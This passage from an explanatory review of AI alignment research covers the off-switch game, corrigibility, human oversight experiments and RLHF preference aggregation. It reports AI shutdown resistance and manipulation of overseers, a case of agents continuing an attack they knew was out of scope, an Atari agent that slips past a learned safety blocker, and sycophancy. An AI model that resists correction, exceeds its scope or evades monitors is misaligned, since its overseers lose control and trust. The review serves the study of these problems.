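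Now suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, perhaps because she misunderstands which tree the robot means. Deferring is then worth

0.7 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.3 × ε × 15 = 7 − 11.5ε,

which is more than 2.5 only while ε is below about 0.39. If she answers at random, deferring is worth 1.25, and the robot serves her better by not asking. The case for deference therefore depends on how good human judgement is. It also depends on how confident the robot is:

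| Chance that she would be glad | Acting | Deferring to someone who never errs | Error rate below which deferring is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 7 | 39% |
| 90% | 7.5 | 9 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 1.5% |

At 99 percent, deferring to a perfect judge gains only 0.15, so even a small cost of asking would cancel the benefit.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

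σ² × (how strongly her choice responds to U) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrides the robot's best guess).

The first part grows with the robot's uncertainty and with her judgement. The second is the expected loss if her overrides had nothing to do with U. In their example, the second part outweighs the first when a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. There is little doubt that the car should drive safely, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human irrationality, and found that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. The conclusions therefore do not depend on a bell curve, but they still depend on the quality of human judgement.

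Developers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what its owner wants. A robot that ignores good evidence of her wishes is less useful to her, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

The theorem describes a possible design, but today's assistants are not built that way. An RLHF reward model usually gives each answer a single score, not a range of possible values for U, so nothing in the standard objective makes the system wait for permission. Recognising what people intend is not enough either. Großmann quotes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. One agent wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope, but that the task was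 impossible and its peers were doing it, so they should continue. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, whose only aim is to maximise U, those agents had a description of what people intended and acted against it.

### Corrigibility

A corrigible system cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Soares and colleagues list four minimum requirements. The system must tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. Any system it builds or becomes must also be correctable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to a badly behaved employee who is crafty enough to stop the company from firing him.

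Soares and colleagues prove that rewarding a system for shutting down when somebody presses a button causes trouble if the reward is too small or too large. Suppose the system expects a score of 100 from its ordinary work. If shutting down scores 10, it gains by keeping the button unpressed, for example by hiding a fault. If shutting down scores 1,000, it gains by getting the button pressed, and might do something harmful to frighten its programmers into pressing it. Setting the two scores equal, a method called utility indifference, removes both incentives in the simplest case. But Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found that one simple version fails if preventing the button press brings even a slight benefit, such as reusing the button's parts.

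Penalizing deception does not remove the problem either, because the system still gains by misleading people in ways the definition of deception does not cover. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating element. It makes more sense to change the heating element.

They also doubted that uncertainty about the goal would be enough. In their example, programmers tell a system to maximise people's internal satisfaction and assume they can express dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The system is uncertain about what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. They expected the system to resist being turned off anyway, because people on drugs would score higher on satisfaction than people left alone.

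*The Off-Switch Game* is partly a reply to that paper. It argues that the robot must be uncertain about the human's utility itself and must treat a press of the switch as evidence about that utility. If the possible goals in the drug example had included "people do not want to be drugged", a person reaching for the switch would have raised the probability the robot assigned to that goal. The disagreement is therefore about whether developers can make the range of possible goals wide enough to include the right one.

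*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) makes the more unusual proposal of giving a system the goal of being shut down. If such a system worked out how to escape human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. The main objection, as in the earlier example of the reward of 1,000, is that the system would manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button. The paper argues that this problem is less serious than it sounds.

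### When the system has learned enough

The table for the gardening robot also points to a problem with deference over time. As the robot learns, it becomes more confident and has less to gain from asking. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an online reference article, develops this into a general objection to relying on uncertainty.

Suppose a system considers two goals equally likely to be correct, and people know which one is. A compromise between the goals would score 40 out of 100 under either. If the system shuts down, people will pursue the correct goal themselves and score 60, so shutting down beats the compromise even though people are less capable than the system. But the system might instead avoid shutdown, learn the correct goal by watching people, and then pursue it and score 90. If it can foresee this, it has reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

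One reply is that this may not be a bad thing if the system has learned correctly. A score of 90 is then better for people as well, and switching the system off would be a mistake by their own standards. Arbital accepts that a system that reliably learned what people value would largely solve the alignment problem. The danger is that the system becomes confident of something false and then treats human objections as the car treats the toddler's. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, imagines an AI system that is certain it should fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and is unsure only what that colour is.

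People may also continue to know things that the system does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly could lack a fact that makes its plan disastrous. Changes in people's values would also add uncertainty, if the system's model allowed for them. But neither point gives the system a reason to keep the switch working, because it could stay on and learn these things by asking or watching people. *The Off-Switch Game* admits that when the robot has other sources of information, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn more and decide for itself.

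The objection shows that uncertainty does not guarantee that a system will keep deferring to humans. Uncertainty may still help early on, when the system knows least and its mistakes are easiest to repair, as long as the system does not plan so far ahead that it resists correction from the start.

### Should a robot obey a person who is wrong?

Machines should not always defer to people. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked what an owner loses if a robot follows every order.

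In their model, she orders an action each turn, and the robot can obey or do something else. Her orders are usually sensible but sometimes mistaken. They prove that a robot that correctly infers her preferences from all her past orders does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and does better whenever she is less than perfectly rational. The more mistakes she makes, the more she eventually gains from the robot's independence, although it also takes longer to learn from her. In simulations with one common method of inference, the robot obeyed most orders at first, but eventually obeyed only those that were best for her. This is the outcome feared in the previous objection, but here it is an improvement because the robot's model is correct.

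The result changes when the robot's model of its owner's preferences is incomplete. Suppose a robot that plans walks takes account of distance and weather, but has no way to represent that its owner avoids the street where somebody robbed her. It treats her detours as mistakes and overrules them. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and the owner could be better off with a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still served the owner better than a robot that always obeyed.

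Milli and colleagues suggest a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys all of its first ten orders and checks whether they fit its model. If they often don't, the robot should go on obeying. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now developers should make them err on the side of obedience.

This conclusion is reasonable, but it makes deference temporary. Someone will have to decide when the robot's model is good enough for the robot to stop deferring, and they can't base that decision on the robot's confidence alone.

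### A sign error

Carey shows how badly things can go when the model is wrong and nothing detects the error. In his game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows the risky action's value and gives an order. In 10 percent of cases, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the robot calculates the −50 as +54 and takes the risky action whatever she says. This happens in 5 percent of games and lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average result is about −1.05.

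Adding an off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because 54 is still better than the 0 it expects from stopping. The off-switch theorem does not apply because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are sound. Carey then considers a robot with hard-coded shutdown, which stops on command whatever it calculates. The human can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But the loss returns if the robot can avoid the place where the switch works.

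Developers need a stop button most when everything else has failed, and the robot's model of human preferences is one of the things that can fail. Carey argues that shutdown should therefore depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers have checked. This is a strong objection to relying on the robot's uncertainty alone to keep humans in control, but not to human control itself. A developer can use uncertainty to reduce the robot's incentive to get round the switch, and also hard-code shutdown in case the robot is certain of something false.

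### Four and a half hours of Atari

The off-switch game does not account for the demands on the human's attention. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) measured how much effort it takes for a person to watch an agent learn. A standard reinforcement-learning agent learns that an action is disastrous only by trying it or something similar, so someone else has to prevent its first disaster.

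The experiments used three Atari games, each with a defined "catastrophe": moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. For the first four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched the game in slow motion, blocked catastrophic actions and substituted safe ones. The agent also received a penalty for each attempt. A second network, called the Blocker, then learned to imitate the researcher's decisions and took over for the next 12 to 24 hours, while the game ran at full speed.

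Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that earlier training had rewarded for causing catastrophes. Penalties alone were not enough, since agents that were heavily penalized but not blocked continued to cause occasional catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the agents forgot what they had learned. Long after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

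Road Runner was harder. By dying at the right moment, the agent could repeat part of the first level, where it could score more than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably missed this because the position was unlike anything in its training data. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The final rate was one death in 10,000 frames, compared with one in 200 without oversight.

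The human time needed is

seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. But the agent attempted catastrophes often only because it was new to the game. Once it had learned to avoid them, they occurred about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that behaved this well from the start would take 110 days, because a person has to watch a system longer to see it fail when it behaves better. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with dangerous ledges in many distant rooms, the researchers estimated at least a year.

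These conditions were favourable because the game waited for the human, who could recognise each catastrophe and prevent it at the last moment without any skill at the game. To save human time, Saunders and colleagues suggested calling on the person only when the agent meets something unfamiliar, or sending agents to look for catastrophes on purpose. More recent work on robots goes further. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes earlier systems as generally leaving an operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. Its design has a second learning agent decide when to step in and supply the correction, and keeps human takeover as a safety backstop. As with the Blocker, somebody still has to notice when the second agent is wrong.

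### The case against relying on human control

Some researchers accept that people should be able to stop AI systems but do not think this should be the main safeguard. Soares and colleagues consider it unwise to build a system that would resist its creators if it could. They would focus on designing systems that have no incentive to resist, because a sufficiently capable system may find a way around any restriction.

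Großmann doubts that people or machines can monitor AI systems reliably enough. He cites a proof that, for sufficiently general systems, no procedure can always determine in advance whether an action will cause harm. Such proofs concern the worst case, and an imperfect overseer can still prevent many accidents. Großmann also accepts that narrow, well-specified goals are achievable under restricted conditions. His practical point, that human review is difficult to scale, is harder to answer, even though automatic monitors can improve detection by passing suspicious cases to people.

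Großmann also argues that controlling each system separately would not prevent harms that arise from many systems together. If a hundred landlords each used an AI assistant to set rents, every landlord might approve the proposed increases as reasonable, and rents across the city could still become unaffordable. No overseer would have made an obvious mistake, and an off switch in each office would not have helped. He concludes that technical alignment should complement political and institutional measures. But a regulator who can see the whole rental market is still a human in the loop, so this part of the dispute is largely about which people should control what.

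Human control can also be dangerous when it works as intended, because a perfectly deferential system helps whoever controls it. Großmann cites work arguing that alignment methods can be used for censorship and manipulation. If the controller means harm, the only protection comes from other people who can restrain him.

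## Can feedback show what people value if they are inconsistent and disagree?

People make mistakes, change their minds and disagree with each other, so their ratings and choices are imperfect evidence of what they value. With a single rater, how well the feedback shows what she values depends largely on whether her mistakes are random or follow a pattern.

Suppose a woman comparing recipes prefers the simpler one 75 percent of the time, but lapses of attention reverse one in five of her judgements at random. The simpler recipe then wins

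0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65 percent

of her comparisons. The gap between the two scores in the reward model shrinks from 1.10 to 0.62, but the order is still right. Developers need about three times as many comparisons to be equally sure of that order, and if they know her error rate, they can work back to the original 75 percent.

Now suppose she pays attention throughout, but the elaborate recipes have better photographs. In 40 percent of the cases where she would rather cook the simpler dish, she picks the elaborate one because of its photograph. The simpler recipe then wins only 0.75 × 0.6 = 45 percent of comparisons, and the reward model ranks the elaborate one first. Collecting more comparisons strengthens the evidence for the wrong ranking, because these mistakes all favour the elaborate recipe.

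*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of the harmless case. With enough data and under a mild further condition, the reward model ranks answers by their average value if the noise in people's judgements is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. Photographs break this assumption because they affect judgements of some recipes more than others.

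### How often raters agree

The InstructGPT team found that the raters who supplied its training data agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. There are at least two possible explanations. Perhaps every comparison has a right answer, and each rater independently misses it 16 percent of the time. Two raters would then agree in 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73 percent, of cases. Or perhaps nobody makes mistakes, but opinion is evenly split on 54 percent of the comparisons and unanimous on the rest, which gives 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5, also 73 percent. Hiring more raters would help find the right answers in the first case, but would only measure the split more precisely in the second. Asking the same raters again would help distinguish the two cases, because raters who make mistakes would often contradict themselves.

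Most methods for cleaning up feedback assume there is a right answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliable each rater is without knowing the right answers. The method estimates the true label of every comparison (A, B or a tie) from the votes, scores each rater by how well her labels match those estimates, and then estimates the labels again, giving more weight to reliable raters. It repeats this until the estimates settle. A rater's score is her chance of giving the correct label, averaged over the three possible true labels, so someone labelling at random would score about 0.33.

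In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, the average score was 0.646. In a second dataset, HelpSteer2, it was 0.617, but that figure is less trustworthy because the dataset does not identify its raters, so the researchers used the position of each judgement in the record as a substitute. When every vote counted equally, 12 percent of the MultiPref comparisons were ties. Weighting votes for reliability raised this to 29 percent, which suggests that many apparent preferences in the original data were probably too weak to learn from.

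The researchers dropped the ties and gave more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed. With DPO, this raised one 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on Arena-Hard, an automated test of difficult requests, from 43.7 to 46.6 percent. Gains were larger for a training method more sensitive to bad labels, but a few results for a stronger model fell slightly.

Allowing for unreliable raters can improve training, but it may also count principled disagreement as unreliability. If most raters want detailed answers and one consistently wants short ones, she will get a low reliability score even if she judges carefully. Huang and colleagues say that the "true" preference is a statistical summary and need not be objectively correct, but training still treats it as the target.

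### The same moves, the opposite goal

Even a perfect record of what somebody does would not reveal what he wants. A man who nearly always wins at chess may be a good player who wants to win, or a perfectly irrational player who wants to lose but always picks the move that serves this goal worst. Both would make the same move in every position, so nobody could tell them apart by watching more games.

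Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turn this into a general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a goal R plus a planner p, a rule that turns goals into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. If p acting on R produces the observed behaviour, then so does a planner that is given −R, reverses it, and acts as p would. More generally, any goal fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough.

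This problem is worse than the ambiguity about the woman who cycles to work. Her employer could make the trains free and see whether she still cycles. If she acts rationally, enough such experiments would narrow down her reasons. But the two explanations of the chess player's behavior make identical predictions in every experiment. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, without some assumption about how rational people are, an AI system cannot protect itself by acting cautiously either. Whatever it does, it will fall short on some goal consistent with the evidence by at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

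The ambiguity also exists in the formula behind RLHF. Suppose a number k measures how reliably people choose what they value:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(k · (r(A) − r(B))).

People choose A 75 percent of the time both when k = 1 and A is better by 1.10 and when k = −1 and A is worse by 1.10. Standard reward models set k to 1, which assumes that people tend to choose the better answer.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory, and find that choosing the simplest does not help here. Reversing both the planner and the goal adds little more than two minus signs to the program. Some empty explanations are even simpler, for example that the man wants nothing and just happens to make these moves, or that his only goal is to make whatever move he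 makes.

A realistic explanation has to include much more detail, because human biases are detailed. In one cited experiment, thinking about the last digits of a social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need the size of every such effect. The claim that realistic explanations are longer than empty ones is a plausible conjecture. The other results are proven, given a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

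Nobody who watched the chess player would think he wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, not drawn from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They say their result is "no reason for despair" and hope that a few assumptions plus enough data will be sufficient. But somebody has to choose those assumptions, and people's views of what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order in which questions are asked.

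### Assumptions and tests

The weak assumption that people choose what they value more often than not is enough to infer that the chess player wants to win. Ordinary cases are less clear. Owain Evans, a researcher interviewed in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), described somebody who has promised to clean the house but cannot resist a last-minute invitation to a party. Going to the party might be a lapse, or the person might value living for the moment.

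Other kinds of feedback can help here. If he regrets the party the next morning and asks a friend not to invite him again on cleaning days, going was probably a lapse. Evans also mentions a more regular pattern, in which people plan at night to get up early and exercise, then prefer to stay in bed. A system can learn to predict this change of mind, but whether it should help the person get up or stay in bed is a question of value that the prediction doesn't settle.

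*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a further assumption, that people use their limited time and attention fairly well. This makes some mistakes more plausible than others. A shopper who buys the first acceptable toaster is probably saving effort, so a system should not conclude that she likes that toaster best. The assumption is more informative than a long list of known biases, which would miss any that psychologists have not found yet.

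A system could also test people instead of only watching them. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated user who repeatedly chooses between options, each with a fixed chance of success. The user learns from the results but may misperceive them, and an observer who sees only the choices tries to work out whether the user is biased.

Suppose the user mistakes half of all failures for successes, and an option actually succeeds 40 percent of the time. To the user, it appears to succeed in 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70 percent of cases. Biechy and colleagues prove that this user behaves exactly like an unbiased one whose option succeeds 70 percent of the time. An observer therefore cannot tell from the choices which user it is watching, however long it watches.

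Confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe, is easier to detect with an experiment. The observer makes the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. Suppose the user's experience so far amounts to nine successes and one failure. After 20 forced failures, an accurate user would estimate the success rate at 9 in 30 and probably try another option. A user who took every failure for a success would estimate it at 29 in 30 and keep choosing the same one. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the user starts out confident enough, the observer can tell the two kinds of user apart with any desired accuracy after a finite run of failures.

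The same test can fail to detect a bias that does not depend on beliefs. If a user sometimes overlooks successes but always notices failures, she sees forced failures just as anyone else would. The proofs also assume that the observer knows how the user learns and what counts as a failure. Such tests can therefore show that a user misjudges results, but not which results she cares about. Making a product fail on purpose also has a drawback for the user, although the paper includes a version that never overrides her choices.

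### Preferences and values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to preference learning as a whole. They argue that even if a system recovered a person's preferences without error, it would not have learned that person's values.

One of their reasons is that people form preferences from values and other reasons for acting, but a comparison records only the preference. A rater may choose a blunt answer because it is honest or because she enjoys seeing people put down. The comparison is the same in both cases, but which answer to give to the next question depends on her reason.

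People also have values that they cannot put on a single scale. A woman might be unable to say whether a job near her ageing parents is better than a research post abroad. She would probably remain undecided even if the research post paid slightly more, whereas the extra money would settle the matter if she considered the two jobs exactly equal. No pair of scores can represent this, because any increase breaks a tie between equal numbers. A reward model would treat her as indifferent, even though she cares a great deal about both options.

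Like Gabriel, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that some preferences are unacceptable, however consistent they are. They therefore propose aligning each system with standards that suit its role and that the people affected negotiate. For example, if a student asks an AI tutor to write his essay, a tutor following the standards of good tutoring would help him write it himself, even though he would prefer to have it written for him.

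A defender of preferences could reasonably reply that the student also wants to pass his exam, and that a system which took this into account would behave like a good tutor. But someone still has to decide which of his preferences should prevail. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that preferences exist at several levels and over different periods of time, and that it is unclear which level should have authority. The paper adds that people form preferences partly by interacting with the system, so a system might satisfy people by changing what they want.

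Another reply is that developers would also have to learn standards from human judgement. A rater who decides whether an answer is good tutoring can make mistakes and disagree with her colleagues, so the same problems return. Still, asking raters what counts as good tutoring, rather than which answer they like, may reduce these problems, since raters who would each like a different essay might agree that a tutor should not write it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current practice mixes up these two kinds of judgement.

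The objection also matters less for some tasks than for others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value off against another, and they present their paper as a critical review, not a decisive argument. A system that ranks delivery routes can probably treat time and fuel as amounts on one scale, but that assumption isn't safe for a general-purpose assistant that advises people about jobs, parents and essays.

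### How pooling settles disagreements

RLHF usually combines the judgements of many raters into one reward model, whose input does not identify who made each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input "hidden context", such as the rater's identity, mood, or reading of the instructions.

They prove that a reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly chosen pairs and a separate score for every answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), traces the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, long before RLHF.

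Suppose raters rank three answers to a question. Sixty percent rank them A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A wins both of its contests by a majority, but B has the highest average, so the reward model ranks B first. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these figures gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that B would beat A about 58 percent of the time, although A beats B 60 percent of the time in the data. If the language model starts equally likely to give each answer and β = 0.1, training makes it answer B about 95 percent of the time.

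Choosing B is not obviously wrong. Nobody ranks it last, while 40 percent of raters rank A last, and Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable compromises. Critics of the rule respond that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. Which answer is really better depends on how strongly people feel, which comparisons leave out. Here are two ways the raters might value the answers, on a scale from 0 to 10:

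| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: majority (60%) | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Case 1: minority (40%) | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Case 1: average | 6.0 | 9.4 | 2.0 |
| Case 2: majority (60%) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 2: minority (40%) | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Case 2: average | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

If everyone chooses the answer they value more, both cases produce the same comparisons, even though B is much better in the first case and A is much better in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can rank answers by their average value from comparisons alone.

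Their main example is a chatbot that advises students in the United States about university admissions. Most of its users have well-off parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose the information has a value of 10 for the poorer 20 percent of users and −1 for the rest, whose time it wastes. Including it then has an average value of 1.2, but answers that include it lose 80 percent of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

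Developers can also change the result without meaning to. Every rater places C directly below B, so C might be a clumsier version of B. Without C, A wins by 60 percent to 40. Adding C puts B first, because every rater prefers B to C. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity especially relevant to language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that resemble many others. This works if raters' choices change only gradually as the wording changes, but engineers still have to decide how to measure resemblance.

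Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model. This replaces one voting rule with another, although it looks like routine data cleaning. In the example, it changes the winner to A, which wins both votes.

Raters may also have a reason to lie. If everyone in the majority pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 0.4 and A would come first with 0.6. Paid raters who see a few random pairs have little opportunity or motive to do this, but an organised group of users clicking feedback buttons might have both.

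Real reward models also cannot score each answer independently. They calculate scores from features of the answers, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this type can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. Unrestricted Borda count would never do that. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are in practice.

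### Detecting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Developers can then treat a wide range as a warning that something missing from the data affects people's judgements.

They tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers in which raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The model was not given the criterion used for each pair. When they trained it on only one type of comparison, the answers explained 77 to 89 percent of the variation in the scores from one version of the model. When they combined the two types, this fell to 53 percent, a sign that the scores reflected the conflict between the two criteria.

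The conflict has practical consequences. The researchers collected "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often a reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one. A standard model trained on the combined data did so for 25 percent of the prompts. A model that predicted ranges did so for 13 percent when the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range. It recognised helpful answers with 66 percent accuracy, compared with 68 percent for the standard model.

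Judging each answer by its lowest score gives a veto to whoever likes it least. That is sensible for instructions that could hurt somebody. In the admissions example, the result could depend on whether the lowest score reflects the poorer students' loss or the richer students' irritation. Developers can therefore know that people disagree without knowing whose view should prevail.

### Who the raters are

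*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected judgements from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, a much wider group than InstructGPT's contractors. In late 2023 they held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers from "terrible" to "perfect". The researchers encouraged them to raise controversial subjects and matters related to their values, and did not tell them what a good answer looks like. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so other researchers can study whose preferences a model reflects.

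Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in a model on a 100-point scale. They largely agreed about factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, which had average ratings of 86 to 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Roughly a third of participants rated this below 28 or above 80. People therefore differ both in their values and in whether they want an AI system to share them.

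Participants' survey responses were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing particular answers. This fits the argument that preferences depend on context, but Kirk and colleagues warn that the design of the task or the models might also explain it.

PRISM is more varied than most feedback data, but it does not represent humanity. All participants spoke English and worked through an online platform, and the sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated. It included samples of 300 people each from Britain and the United States, matched to census data, which made those two countries more prominent in the dataset as a whole. Newer work has not replaced PRISM. MultiPref has several judgements of each comparison but only 227 raters. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of models tailored to individual users, still relies on the PRISM conversations because few other datasets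 link people's profiles to their ratings.

### Voting rules

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into a group decision, offers alternatives to Borda count. One of them, the maximal lottery, can pick randomly among several answers, with a set probability for each. Suppose three equal groups rank the answers A, B, C, then B, C, A, and then C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no answer beats both of the others. The maximal lottery picks each answer a third of the time. Nash learning from human feedback trains language models towards this kind of result by having policies compete against each other, without reducing the comparisons to one score per answer.

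Halpern and colleagues report a proof that maximal lotteries have the best possible worst case, measured by how far the average value of the chosen answers can fall below the best achievable. The worst cases of both maximal lotteries and Borda count get worse as raters choose the better answer more consistently, because people who always choose the better answer don't show how much better it is. As consistency increases, Borda count's worst case becomes at least twice as bad as that of a maximal lottery.

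But in the earlier example with a 60–40 split, A beats every other answer, so the maximal lottery always chooses A, the minority's last choice. Borda count would have chosen an answer that everyone ranked first or second.

Neither rule can show whether a high average is the right aim. An answer worth 2 to everybody has the same average as one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. Someone who cares about equality would prefer the first, and could rank the answers by multiplying the values instead (2 × 2 = 4, compared with 3 × 1 = 3). One comparison from each rater cannot show which answer benefits people more equally, but two from each can be enough under certain assumptions. Developers could therefore apply many more rules if they collected slightly richer feedback.

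### Several models

Developers can also stop looking for one answer that suits everybody. They can sort raters into groups, train a reward model for each group, and show users several answers or let them choose whose judgement to follow. Other methods estimate an individual's tastes from a few comparisons and adjust a shared model to match them.

Personalisation works well for recipes, where a vegetarian and a hunter can have different assistants without affecting each other, but less well when someone other than the user bears the consequences. If a landlord's assistant learns to write threatening letters because he likes them, his tenants have no say. Halpern and colleagues also note that personalised systems may narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. Developers still have to decide how to divide people into groups, which differences deserve a separate model, and which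 rules should apply to everyone.

### Deliberation over principles

A third approach is to have people agree on principles before anyone trains a model. Participants can give reasons, hear objections and change their minds, which a rater choosing between two answers cannot do. Halpern and colleagues describe AI tools that help groups draft statements most members can accept. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favour agreement, arguing that people with very different values may still accept common standards for a tutor or a medical adviser.

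Principles still need interpretation. People who agree that an assistant should keep users' secrets and help prevent serious harm may still disagree about what it should do when a user admits to driving after drinking. Halpern and colleagues point out that a written set of principles is itself the result of combining preferences, and that somebody must use discretion when principles conflict. Deliberation also leaves open who should take part and whether the company has to follow the result.

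In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) concludes that alignment is a question of governance, because a system can only be aligned with particular people, to some degree and with some disadvantage to others. He therefore wants institutions that let people keep challenging a system's goals after its release. His example is predictive policing, in which software trained on biased arrest records directs officers to particular neighbourhoods. The residents are most affected by its mistakes and have the least opportunity to correct them.

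## What does training do with the biases of the people who give feedback?

Disagreement among raters is visible in the data as conflicting votes. A bias that most raters share produces no such conflict, and training treats it as part of what people want. The main example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice.

### Measuring a bias

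Raters may prefer long, confident, neatly formatted or agreeable answers because those answers are better, so the preference alone doesn't show bias. Researchers have to separate the effect of the feature from the quality of the answer. They can write two versions of an answer that differ only in that feature and ask raters to choose. They can also use existing comparisons to estimate how much the feature raises an answer's chance of being chosen when other qualities are equal.

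Length, headings, lists and other features of style are the easiest to handle because a program can measure them. Confidence is harder, because an assured tone helps the reader when the answer is right. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured how far a model's chosen answer was ahead of its second choice. The training that follows text prediction multiplied this lead by about two to twenty, but accuracy on three of the four tests changed by only a few points. Raters may have rewarded confidence, but training on any consistent preference can also sharpen a model's choices, as when a 75 percent preference became a 90 percent one.

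Nobody can measure sycophancy from the answer alone, because whether a reply like "Yes, that's right" is sycophantic depends on what the user claimed and whether it is true.

### Agreement in the preference data

Much of the case for blaming human feedback comes from a paper by Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023). They tested five leading assistants of the time and found all of them sycophantic across four kinds of writing task. Later studies have copied their ways of applying pressure, such as having the user add a wrong guess to the question or respond to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

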